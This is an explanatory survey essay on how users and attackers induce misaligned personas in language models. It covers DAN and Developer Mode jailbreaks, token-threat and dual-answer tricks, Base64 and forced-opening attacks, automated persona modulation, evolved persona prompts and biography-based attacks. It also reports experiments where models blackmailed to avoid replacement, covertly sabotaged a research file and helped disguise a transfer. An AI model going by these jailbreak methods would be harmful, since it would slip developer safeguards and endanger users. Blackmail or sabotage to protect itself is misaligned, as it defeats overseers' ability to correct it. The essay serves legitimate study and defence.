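# Inducing misaligned characters in language models as a form of misuse

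## Characters, the Assistant and the role-play objection

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write as almost any character, and when they have tools they can act as one too. Since 2022, when ChatGPT users began sharing the DAN prompts, people have put models into harmful characters to get what developers had trained the models to withhold. This practice is a security problem, and it also bears on a debate among AI safety researchers about what an experiment proves when a model misbehaves in it, because some critics hold that the model was only playing a part.

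A persona, or character, is a coherent set of traits, aims and ways of speaking that a language model acts out in its output. A misaligned character is one whose aims or conduct conflict with what the developer and the legitimate user want.

### From predicting text to playing a part

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. The result is a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token after any sequence of n tokens. To generate text, software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

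Much pre-training text is by people or about them, so predicting it well takes some model of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, illustrates this with a story. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model must in some way represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The same goes for a quarrel on a web forum or a politician's speech. After pre-training, a model can continue a physician's lines or a swindler's, depending on the preceding text.

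Formatting alone turns such a model into a rudimentary assistant. The developer lays out a document as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", inserts the user's question, and has the model write the Assistant's next lines. In the second stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the model so that those lines are more often helpful and accurate and less often harmful. The Assistant is the default helpful character that a developer trains a model to enact. In what they call the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues propose that post-training fills in this character's traits but does not change the basic arrangement, so the user is still reading the lines of a character whom the underlying model simulates.

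They do not claim that the idea is original. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had already described dialogue systems this way, comparing the model to an improviser more than to an actor with a script. They use the game of twenty questions as an example. If a user asks a model to think of an object and later gives up guessing, the model will name something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one. In Shanahan and colleagues' account, the conversation similarly leaves a range of characters open, and each new line narrows the range. The developer's opening description of the Assistant is short, and the conversation extends or overwrites it. A user can therefore bring the model, "deliberately or unwittingly", to play a part that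 its designers did not intend. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models before post-training, and they left open how far their account applies after it.

Some newer evidence suggests that much of it does survive. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express wishes to harm people, which have no obvious connection with insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that a character who plants a security hole unasked is quite possibly malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like such a character. A variant of the experiment supports their explanation. When the user's message explicitly requested insecure code, training on the same code did not produce the broad change.

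A cue can also elicit a stock character without further training. Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about concealing a secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a standard example in stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded that goal, and they trace it to the AI characters in the pre-training text. Experiments with pre-training text support this explanation. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), extra material about misaligned AI slightly raised the rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions, from 45% to 51%, while extra material about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. The reduction carried over to questions for which the researchers had generated no matching documents.

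Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a model's conduct the Assistant's character explains. The views they lay out range from one in which the underlying model has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask, to one in which it resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no aims. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it strongly disprefers. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, whereas the pre-trained model typically wrote the two about equally often across versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's message. That counts against treating the trained model as a pure text predictor, although each of the rival views has some way to accommodate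 it. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, adds that future models may become less persona-like as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

How far a model's conduct follows from its character matters a good deal for misuse, because to that extent whoever chooses the character has also chosen much of the conduct.

### The blackmail experiments and the objection to them

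The disputed experiments mostly concern agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. An agent can do harm through misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment is harmful conduct by an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, give an example of each from simulated workplaces. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company. At his request, it sends investors a figure that his lawyer has not approved, then edits a spreadsheet to disguise a $35,000 transfer to him. This is misuse, and the ordinary assistant complied without Marcus having to induce a special character. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research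 agent, objects to an experiment and secretly replaces a file so that the experiment has no effect. It covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs without being asked. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and tuned their scenarios to particular models, so they warn against ranking models by such rates.

An older experiment drew the most criticism. It appeared in May 2025 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the passage at length on his weblog. In the experiment, Opus 4 serves as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails imply that the company will soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement is having an extramarital affair. The system prompt, standing instructions that precede the conversation, tells the model to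 consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement.

The 84% figure is an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given input produces a specified behaviour when the model's answer is sampled once. The experiment did not estimate how often scenarios like this one occur in ordinary use.

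Anthropic followed up in June 2025 with a study of models from several developers. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the claims and the dispute that followed. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, said he had gone through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to commit blackmail. He and his colleagues had to make the chief executive unreachable, have other employees try and fail to change the decision, and set an imminent deadline, until a harmful act seemed like the only option left. The finished prompts worked without modification on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1.

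Critics replied that the testers had, in effect, written a script in which an AI is about to be shut down and the man who will do it has a guilty secret. A text predictor trained on a great deal of science fiction should be expected to continue the story. On this reading, the 84% figure reflects how plainly the scenario pointed towards blackmail, and is very weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

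The role-play objection is the claim that misbehaviour seen in experiments is role-playing and reveals no goals of the model's own. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, defined role-playing for a July 2026 poll of alignment researchers and forum readers. They count behaviour as role-playing if it arises because the model enacts a persona that the setup cues, or because it misunderstands the task. They contrast this with behaviour that comes from stable goals, which would persist across contexts. This contrast suggests testing whether the model pursues the same aim when the names, plot and wording change. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that many studies of misalignment in human-like terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

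Anthropic's later research supports much of the critics' case. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, and concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chat without tools. When given access to the company's mailbox, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and followed patterns from its pre-training text for how an AI behaves in such a story. In a related test involving an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, though it still misbehaved at a high rate under its own name. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rates of misbehavior, although none of the stories targeted blackmail.

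Another finding is harder to reconcile with the objection. Researchers asked Claude whether it thought the scenario was real or a test. According to the account that thezvi reproduces, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it answered "real" and in 6.5% of those where it answered "evaluation". A model that was knowingly playing along with a fiction should blackmail more often when it answered "evaluation". The figures are not conclusive, though, because a character in a story also believes the story is real.

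The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist called the research "deeply, offensively unserious" and rewrote the scenario to resemble ordinary business use. To the writer's surprise, Opus 4 still very often acted strategically to preserve itself. Nostalgebraist later noted that the system prompt's line about pursuing goals seemed to matter a great deal, but Lynch maintains that the behaviour persists without that line.

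According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues caution that a low score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

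### Who supplies the cue

If the critics are right that the model was role-playing when it resorted to blackmail, then a few emails and one line of instructions were enough to make it play a blackmailer, even though the testers who wrote them hadn't asked for any crime. If a setup can cue a harmful character by accident, someone can cue one on purpose. The question is whether the danger disappears if the misbehaviour is role-play, or whether it then lies with whoever can assign the role. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a user would take little comfort in learning that an agent was only playing a role when it tricked them into sending real money to a real bank account.

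The answer may differ with the person who supplies the cue, and sometimes there is no such person.

The person who induces a misaligned character is often the user. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks, including DAN, work through a character. Persona modulation does this deliberately, with the user first steering the model into a character likely to comply and then making the harmful request. A business that induces such a character through the system prompt for its own product is also engaged in misuse, since it too instructs the model openly. Before release, an early version of Claude Opus 4 followed harmful system prompts so readily that, as Willison notes, it tried to help find weapons-grade nuclear material on a simulated dark web. Researchers usually score these methods by attack success rate, the share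 of attempts that produce the intended behaviour.

A third party can instead supply the cue without talking to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the third party hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as a web page, document or email. If the injected text induces a persona in another person's model or agent, the result is a planted character. Some agents also load an identity file at the start of each session, which describes who the agent is and how it should behave. An attacker who can alter that file may not need to repeat the injection. A planted character meets both definitions given above. It is misuse because the attacker intends the harm, and it is misalignment from the developer's and user's standpoint because neither of them intended it.

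Sometimes nobody supplies the cue on purpose. A model can move away from the Assistant over a long conversation, with or without an attacker, which researchers call persona drift. Training text can also cause a model to adopt another character. Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that an early checkpoint of Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because transcripts of that research were in the training data. If nobody induced the character on purpose, the harm it causes is misalignment, not misuse.

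The blackmail experiments imitate this last case. The testers wrote every email to stand in for circumstances that might arise without anyone planning them. An attacker who knew the published scenario could send much the same emails to a working agent, and the text reaching the model would be no different.

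## DAN and the hand-written characters that followed

The best-known early attempts to give a model a rule-breaking character came from ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by mid-December Reddit users were sharing a prompt that asked it to answer as DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", an AI that supposedly did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first guide to 15 December and credits a user called Seabout, whereas Gorrell's *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* credits a user called walkerspider.

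The people who wrote the early DAN prompts were mostly playing. Business Insider's *Reddit users have created a ChatGPT alter-ego* traces DAN to a man it calls Walker, who had "neutral" intentions. His DAN claimed it could read people's thoughts and brought up the "context" of Hitler's atrocities. Dozens of other users then wrote their own versions. David Blunk, who came up with DAN 3.0, told Business Insider there was a "fun side" to getting ChatGPT to break its rules. Gorrell also saw a political motive, since many people believed ChatGPT had a left-wing bias.

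### What the versions added

On 4 February 2023 a Reddit user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a threat. DAN started with 35 tokens, meaning points in a game, lost four each time it refused on ethical grounds, and would cease to exist if it ran out. According to Vice, the author claimed that this system could make ChatGPT say almost anything out of "fear". A later version started with ten tokens, took away five for each refusal and gave back five for each answer in character. No software kept the score, so the threat was only more text for the model to continue. It could work only if the model kept writing DAN as a character who wanted to survive.

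In other versions, the user asked for two labelled answers to every question, one from the normal ChatGPT and one from DAN. The model could then refuse in the first answer and comply in the second.

Reports differ on how well this worked. Tangermann, in *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT*, described the trick as astonishingly easy, and Business Insider got answers about making crack cocaine. When Gorrell asked for help stealing candy from a petrol station, ChatGPT readily took on the role of DAN and seemed afraid, but it wouldn't help. He estimated that for every Reddit comment reporting success, two reported failure. His attempt shows that a model can adopt a character's name and manner and keep the Assistant's refusals.

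OpenAI declined to comment to Vice, so its changes in response to DAN must mostly be inferred. Know Your Meme reports that as OpenAI caught on, users kept rewriting the prompt, both to evade the countermeasures and to make DAN more mischievous.

### The parts of a character prompt

Most of these prompts gave the model a new identity, with a name and some traits, and explained why the old rules did not bind it. DAN had supposedly broken free of them. The "Developer Mode" prompts gave a longer explanation, in which OpenAI had once run an uncensored ChatGPT for internal testing, but the model's training data ended too early to mention it. The prompts usually also included a way to keep the model in character, such as the token penalty or a set phrase the user could use to call DAN back.

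Many authors also forbade the character from admitting that it couldn't do something and told it to make up whatever it didn't know. This removed one kind of refusal, but it also meant that a compliant answer might be false.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, sorted 448 jailbreak prompts from the web into five categories. Two consist largely of characters. In "role play", the model takes on a persona or acts out an imagined scenario. In "virtual AI simulation", it pretends to be an AI with higher privileges, an AI that behaves in the opposite way, or a fictional model. The remaining prompts disguise the user's intent, dictate the form of the answer, or mix strategies. Yu and colleagues also asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks, and even inexperienced participants succeeded.

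### What people were sharing in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the fullest record of this period in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, mainly by the tags users had attached. These figures come from the May 2024 revision of the study. The first version, from August 2023, had 666 jailbreak prompts and reported two that succeeded 99% of the time.

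Most of the people involved were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept working on their prompts for over 100 days. One Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. From September 2023, websites such as FlowGPT supplied at least about three quarters of the new jailbreak prompts each month.

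Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of prompts and grouped similar ones into 131 communities. The great majority had fewer than nine prompts. DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widespread community. Its first prompt appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023 and had spread to other forums and Discord a month later. The data contain no new prompts from this community after October 2023, possibly because developers kept patching their models.

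Shen and colleagues did not count how many of the 1,405 prompts used a character, but they published keywords and descriptions for the 11 largest communities, and all 11 show some kind of character. "Dan" is among the top ten keywords in four of them, and "betterdan" appears in a fifth. Prompts in a sixth community call for an AI named Anarchy, and those in a seventh call for ChatGPT in Developer Mode, with opinions and a playful personality. In the other four, the keywords or sample prompts contain names such as Niccolo and AntiGPT, or the vocabulary of role-playing games. The prompts often combined characters with other devices, and the 120 smaller communities may have relied on characters less.

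Some of these characters were malicious as well as disobedient. A sample prompt set in a fictional world describes a DAN that loves to lie, hides its malice behind a friendly manner and tries to convince the user that unethical practices are ethical. This DAN is supposed to deceive the very user who asked for it, which goes well beyond answering forbidden questions.

Shen and colleagues also mapped the prompts by meaning and found that most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary role-play requests. A filter based only on a prompt's subject would therefore be poor at separating a request for DAN from a request for a game character.

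### How often the prompts worked

Shen and colleagues next tested five prompts from each of the 11 large communities. They took 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, including malware, fraud and hate speech, and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each. They asked six models every question five times with every prompt, which makes 13 × 30 × 5 × 11 × 5 = 107,250 samples per model. An attempt succeeded if the reply answered the question. Another language model judged the replies, and its labels matched human labels about 90% of the time.

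All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so the success rates are no guide to current systems. The prompts succeeded 69% of the time on average on GPT-3.5, the model that then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

The averages overstate the prompts' effect, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. OpenAI's policy also covered requests such as campaign material and tailored legal advice, which the model mostly provided when asked. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of those when asked directly, 52% with an average jailbreak prompt and 100% with the best one.

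After OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 on 6 November 2023, the average success rate fell to 10%. The best of the 55 prompts now worked 48% of the time. The new version still answered direct questions about as often as before, so it had not become stricter about the subjects. It also refused to answer 1 + 1 when the question followed a disabled prompt. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts.

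If so, the safeguard depended heavily on wording. Random typos in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. Three prompts from the smaller communities still worked unchanged more than 80% of the time. OpenAI seems to have taught the system to recognise particular texts, while the model behind it could still play the characters. This also helps explain why users could keep reviving DAN by rewriting it, a process researchers later automated.

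### Competing objectives and the reach of safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the most influential explanation of why a model that refuses a request would grant it when asked to be someone else. It proposes two ways in which safety training fails.

Wei and colleagues call the first failure mode "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a user can write a prompt that sets safety against the other two. For example, the user can ask the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement, then make a harmful request. The phrase itself is harmless, so training to follow instructions favours writing it. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in the pre-training text, so the model tends to carry on and help. This worked on GPT-4 for 22% of 32 harmful requests, but the rate fell to 6% when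 Wei and colleagues changed the opening to "Hello!".

The second is mismatched generalization, in which safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can handle. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. GPT-4 probably learned to read Base64 in pre-training, but its safety training probably included no harmful requests written in it. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests in this form. The weaker GPT-3.5 mostly could not understand them and complied with 3%.

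Wei and colleagues classify DAN as a case of competing objectives, in which other pressures on the model conflict with its safety training. The prompt gives many instructions for playing a part, which draws on the model's training to follow instructions. It also requires each answer to begin with DAN's name in brackets, and an answer that begins that way is unlikely to continue with an apology about OpenAI's policy. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues would also predict this. Competing objectives may also explain Gorrell's failure with the candy, since the safety training could still outweigh the pressure to comply.

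Their tests included several popular characters from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users voted on prompts. AIM combines a role with instructions to be immoral. Evil Confidant is a remorseless character that ignores OpenAI's policy. The rates below show what share of the same 32 requests each model answered in spring 2023, and they too are out of date.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
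|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer Mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer Mode with an opening rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Evil Confidant, as system prompt | 88% | 53% | not tested |

Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. They write that all such attacks failed on it, although their own results show one succeeding 9% of the time. Claude even refused a harmless question, whose answer was "a unicorn", when the prompt used one of these characters. This suggests that the success of characters also depends on what safety training covers, since they largely stopped working once a developer had trained against them.

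The same training did little against attacks without a character. An attack that combined Base64, a forced opening, a ban on the usual refusal phrases and style rules succeeded on 84% of the requests to Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the methods that Wei and colleagues tried got an answer. So a character was a convenient but unnecessary way to exploit the two weaknesses.

That generality is also the account's main limit in explaining characters. Wei and colleagues tested their forced openings and bans on refusal phrases by changing one element at a time. They ran no such test on a character, for example by removing the persona from AIM and keeping its other instructions. Their results therefore do not show how much of AIM's 75% on GPT-4 came from the character rather than the rest of the prompt.

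Evil Confidant provides one of the few direct comparisons, with the same text tested as a user message and as the system prompt. On GPT-4, it failed for all 32 requests as a user message but succeeded on 53% as the system prompt, though ordinary ChatGPT users could not write to the system prompt.

Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how they train their models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis about a poorly understood phenomenon. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports some support for mismatched generalization, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

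The two failure modes concern whether a model refuses, but a character can affect much more than that. In Shen and colleagues' tests, some prompts asked for a character that swore in every sentence, and an automated measure rated over 22% of the resulting answers toxic. The figure was 0.01% for the basic DAN prompts, even though they also asked for forbidden answers. A character's traits could even stop the model from doing what the user wanted. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 wrote a series of political campaign emails, which OpenAI's policy prohibited. Under a prompt for sexual role-play, it declined the same request, explaining that its only purpose was to satisfy men's desires.

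## Automated search for characters that comply

For most of 2023, anyone who wanted a rule-breaking character had to write it by hand, then rewrite it when the developer blocked it. That November, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues used a language model to write the characters (*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, 2023). Later researchers added a program that tests each character and keeps the ones that work. These attacks need only the target model's replies, so they also work on commercial models whose internals are secret.

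### Persona modulation

Persona modulation starts with a category of harm, such as promoting disinformation campaigns. The second step is a misuse instruction, a concrete request in that category. In Shah and colleagues' example, this is a question about how someone might spread their perspective widely. The third step is a persona likely to comply, here an "Aggressive Propagandist", and the last is a prompt that gets the target model to adopt it. Writing this prompt by hand took the most work, because the models generally declined to take on such personas.

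Shah and colleagues hand-wrote a single jailbreak that made GPT-4 act as a compliant research assistant. Given a category, GPT-4 then wrote the instructions, personas and prompts. The weaker GPT-3.5 generally failed at this task.

The experiment covered 43 categories that model providers prohibited. For each category, GPT-4 wrote one instruction, five personas and three prompts per persona. Each target model answered every prompt three times, giving 45 answers per category and 1,935 in total. The table shows the share of each model's answers that contained harmful content.

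| Model | Without a persona | With persona modulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B, an open model | 0.23% | 35.92% |

Shah and colleagues describe the change in GPT-4 as a 185-fold increase. That multiple is imprecise because the 0.23% rate without a persona represents only two of 860 answers (20 in each of 43 categories). The increase is still far too large to be due to chance.

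Claude 2 did worst, even though GPT-4 had written the prompts without any feedback from Claude. This is surprising because Claude v1.3 had resisted so well the popular characters that Wei and colleagues tried earlier that year. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's training covered characters like DAN and AIM but not newly written ones, though Shah and colleagues did not test this.

GPT-4 also judged, yes or no, whether each reply contained harmful content related to the category. Shah and colleagues checked its judgments against 300 replies they had labelled themselves. When GPT-4 flagged a reply as harmful, it was right 91% of the time, but it missed about a third of the harmful ones, so they treat their rates of harmful replies as lower bounds.

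In another respect, the test was lenient, because it counted a bigoted reply to an innocuous question as a success. GPT-4's safeguards stopped it from writing very explicit misuse instructions, so many of them were innocuous on their face. The instruction for sexism asked about the roles of men and women in society, and the one for genocide asked about population control. The automated attack was generally better at eliciting objectionable opinions than harmful technical help. Averaged over the three models, its success rate was 96% for xenophobia, but only 10% for computer malware and 3% for theft.

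Generating the 45 answers for a category cost less than $3 and took under 10 minutes. The same team posted a summary under the same title on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and reported that developing 15 attacks required under $2 and 10 minutes (Pour, rusheb and colleagues, 2023).

GPT-4 sometimes proposed a persona that did not suit the request, and the automated test covered only the first answer. When a person corrected GPT-4's drafts and kept talking to the character, Shah and colleagues got harmful answers to almost every misuse instruction, including instructions for making methamphetamine. They estimate that this takes 10 to 30 minutes per attack, compared with one to four hours to write everything by hand. They withheld their prompts and notified the companies before publishing.

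### Evolved persona prompts

GPT-4 writes the 15 character prompts used in persona modulation, but it gets no feedback on which ones worked. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added that feedback with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, produces variants of them and retains the best. According to *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), such methods suit attacks on language models because the attacker can judge a prompt only by the replies it gets.

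The search started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films. GPT-4o first removed names and background details, leaving mostly personality and manner of speaking. In each round, a language model blended five random pairs of descriptions (crossover) and rewrote, lengthened or shortened five others (mutation). The program then measured how many of 200 harmful requests the target refused under each of the ten new personas. Of the resulting 45 personas, it kept the 35 with the lowest refusal rates.

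Forty rounds took 4.5 hours and produced 400 new personas, which implies about 80,000 test replies. The winning persona went into the system prompt and stayed the same for every request. It contained nothing about weapons, fraud or any other harmful subject.

On AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 98.7% to 1.3%, and GPT-4o's from 99.2% to 0.8%. The abstract claims a smaller reduction of 50–70%, which fits the results for models other than the one the persona was evolved on. On a second benchmark, TrustLLM, the persona evolved on GPT-4o-mini lowered refusals by 72 percentage points on GPT-4o and 50 on Qwen2.5-14B, but by only 19 on Llama-3.1-8B.

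Yet the models gave hardly any more harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check whether each reply contained harmful content. On AdvBench, the share of harmful replies rose from 4.8% to 5.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.7% to 4.4% for GPT-4o. The models no longer refused, but they mostly replied without providing the harmful content requested. The rise was somewhat larger on TrustLLM, from 25.7% to 33.5% for GPT-4o.

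The personas were much more useful in combination with other attacks. One such attack, PAP, gives a harmful request a respectable justification, such as research into public safety. It succeeded on 54.6% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4o by itself and on 71.2% with an evolved persona. Zhang and colleagues put the typical gain at 10–20%, but it varied widely. An attack that writes requests in a form of chat Arabic gained 27 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini, while an attack based on a fixed template lost two points on GPT-4o.

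The selection criterion also affected the kind of character the search produced. When Zhang and colleagues selected for low refusal rates, they got a cheeky joker on GPT-4o-mini and a wandering poet on GPT-4o. When they repeated the search on GPT-4o-mini but selected for harmful answers, they got a charming schemer with a hidden thirst for power. On TrustLLM, the model gave harmful answers 45.1% of the time as the schemer and 28.8% as the joker, even though it refused more often as the schemer. The schemer did not improve PAP, however. This result comes from one character in one search, but it suggests that a misaligned character is not needed to suppress refusals and may help a lot in getting harmful content.

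Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, made the search more efficient. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, a persona gets no credit for producing good descendants. Li and colleagues choose parents by a score that includes this credit:

f(u) = S(u) + c√(2 ln N / (n(u) + 1))

Here S(u) is the success rate of persona u and its descendants, with more distant descendants counting for less. N is the number of personas tested so far, n(u) is how often u has already been a parent, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term favours personas seldom used as parents, which keeps the search from settling too early on one family. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the average success rate nearly reached 90% within ten rounds, while the older algorithm needed more than 25.

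### Why a harmless persona can weaken refusal

It may seem odd that a description of a joker should affect whether a model refuses to help with fraud. But a refusal, like any other output, depends on all the preceding text, including the persona. Li and colleagues express the behaviour that developers would want as

π(safe reply | p, q) ≈ π(safe reply | q)

for every persona p and every harmful request q, where π is the probability the model assigns. The search looks for a p that breaks this rule.

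The wording of the evolved personas suggests how they do so. In the GPT-4o-mini search, one of the 35 original descriptions asked for short sentences, and after 40 rounds 29 did. Requests for rhetorical questions rose from three to 21, and requests for self-deprecating humour from three to 23. A model usually refuses with a sober apology, which would be out of character for a persona that jokes about itself. The persona may therefore compete with the refusal, as Wei and colleagues' bans on stock refusal phrases did.

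This would also explain why refusals vanished while harmful answers stayed rare. The persona keeps the model from using its usual refusal wording, but the model can still recognise a harmful request as well as before, so it deflects in character. If a second attack then disguises the harm, the model lacks both a clear sign of harm and its usual way of declining. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that the persona weakens the refusal mechanism and leaves the model exposed to other attacks.

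Their direct evidence is thin because it comes from a single request to Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which this persona had worked least well. They asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews and estimated which words most influenced the reply. Without the persona, these were "fake", "reviews" and "businesses", and with it they were fragments of "whimsical" and "cheeky", plus "humor".

Li and colleagues tested a defence by training two small models to reply to a harmful request under a persona much as they would without one. They also trained the models on examples of safe and unsafe answers to persona prompts. Attacks with personas from outside the training set then succeeded about 5% of the time, down from 60% on Qwen2.5-7B and 30% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on a role-playing benchmark barely changed. At least in these models, training could largely stop compliance with harmful requests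 in character while preserving the ability to play characters. The examples accounted for most of the reduction, since training on them alone lowered the rates to 10% for Qwen and 7% for Llama. However, Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose from 5% to 9%.

### Biographies written by the target model

*Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the target model helps write the character it will later play. The attacker writes a short outline of a character, such as a scammer, and asks the model, as an expert writer, to turn it into a detailed life story. In a new chat, the attacker supplies this biography, tells the model to become the character and talks to it in role before making the harmful request. Collu and colleagues reason that models differ in what they associate with a trait, so a biography in the model's own words should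 steer it best. The model also has several turns to settle into the character before the request, and attacks through conversation history exploit this effect more fully.

The manual tests used 40 questions about physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud. GPT-3.5-turbo refused 39 of them when asked directly. It gave dangerous information for five when told to play "James Smith", and for 27 when told to play "Marcus Blackwood", a name that ChatGPT had suggested for an adversarial character. With full biographies, the number rose to 38. The name alone was therefore enough to elicit many of the dangerous answers, presumably because such names are associated with villains in the model's training text. The effect differed between models. "Dr. Cynthia Harrington", originally a propagandist, got four dangerous answers from GPT-3.5-turbo and 28 from Gemini 1.5 Flash.

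The 2026 revision of the study adds an automated version, in which a second language model writes the attacker's messages. With 20 attempts per question, it got at least one dangerous answer from GPT-4o-mini on 39 of the 40 questions and from GPT-4.1-mini on all 40. Collu and colleagues left out 113 of the 800 GPT-4o-mini conversations because the second model had refused to write the harmful message. They regard these refusals as failures of their pipeline, not successful defences, and a retry could work in nearly all such cases.

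A biography written by one model can also work on another. Gemini refused to write a biography for a criminal hacker, but it played the hacker when given one from ChatGPT.

Collu and colleagues also tried to reproduce persona modulation and failed, because the model flagged every prompt as a violation of its usage policies. This is weak evidence against the original result. Shah and colleagues had withheld their prompts, so Collu and colleagues may have used worse ones, and the developer may have improved its defences in the meantime.

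### When the character is the product

In role-playing products, the operator chooses the character, and an attack can consist of making the model break it. *RoleBreak* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies questions that cause a character to say something inconsistent with its identity or knowledge. In one example, a model playing Beethoven properly claims not to know the programming language Python, but writes the code when the question is in Chinese. It also gives a textbook explanation of plate tectonics.

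Tang and colleagues identify two causes, which closely resemble Wei and colleagues' two failure modes. Training can cover only a few of the questions users might ask a character, and some questions conflict with the role, such as one asking a Beethoven character about his recent symphony with Mozart. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,013 such questions for 50 characters whose names they had removed. GPT-3.5 broke character in 48% of its replies, Claude 3 Haiku in 41% and Mistral-7B in 64%.

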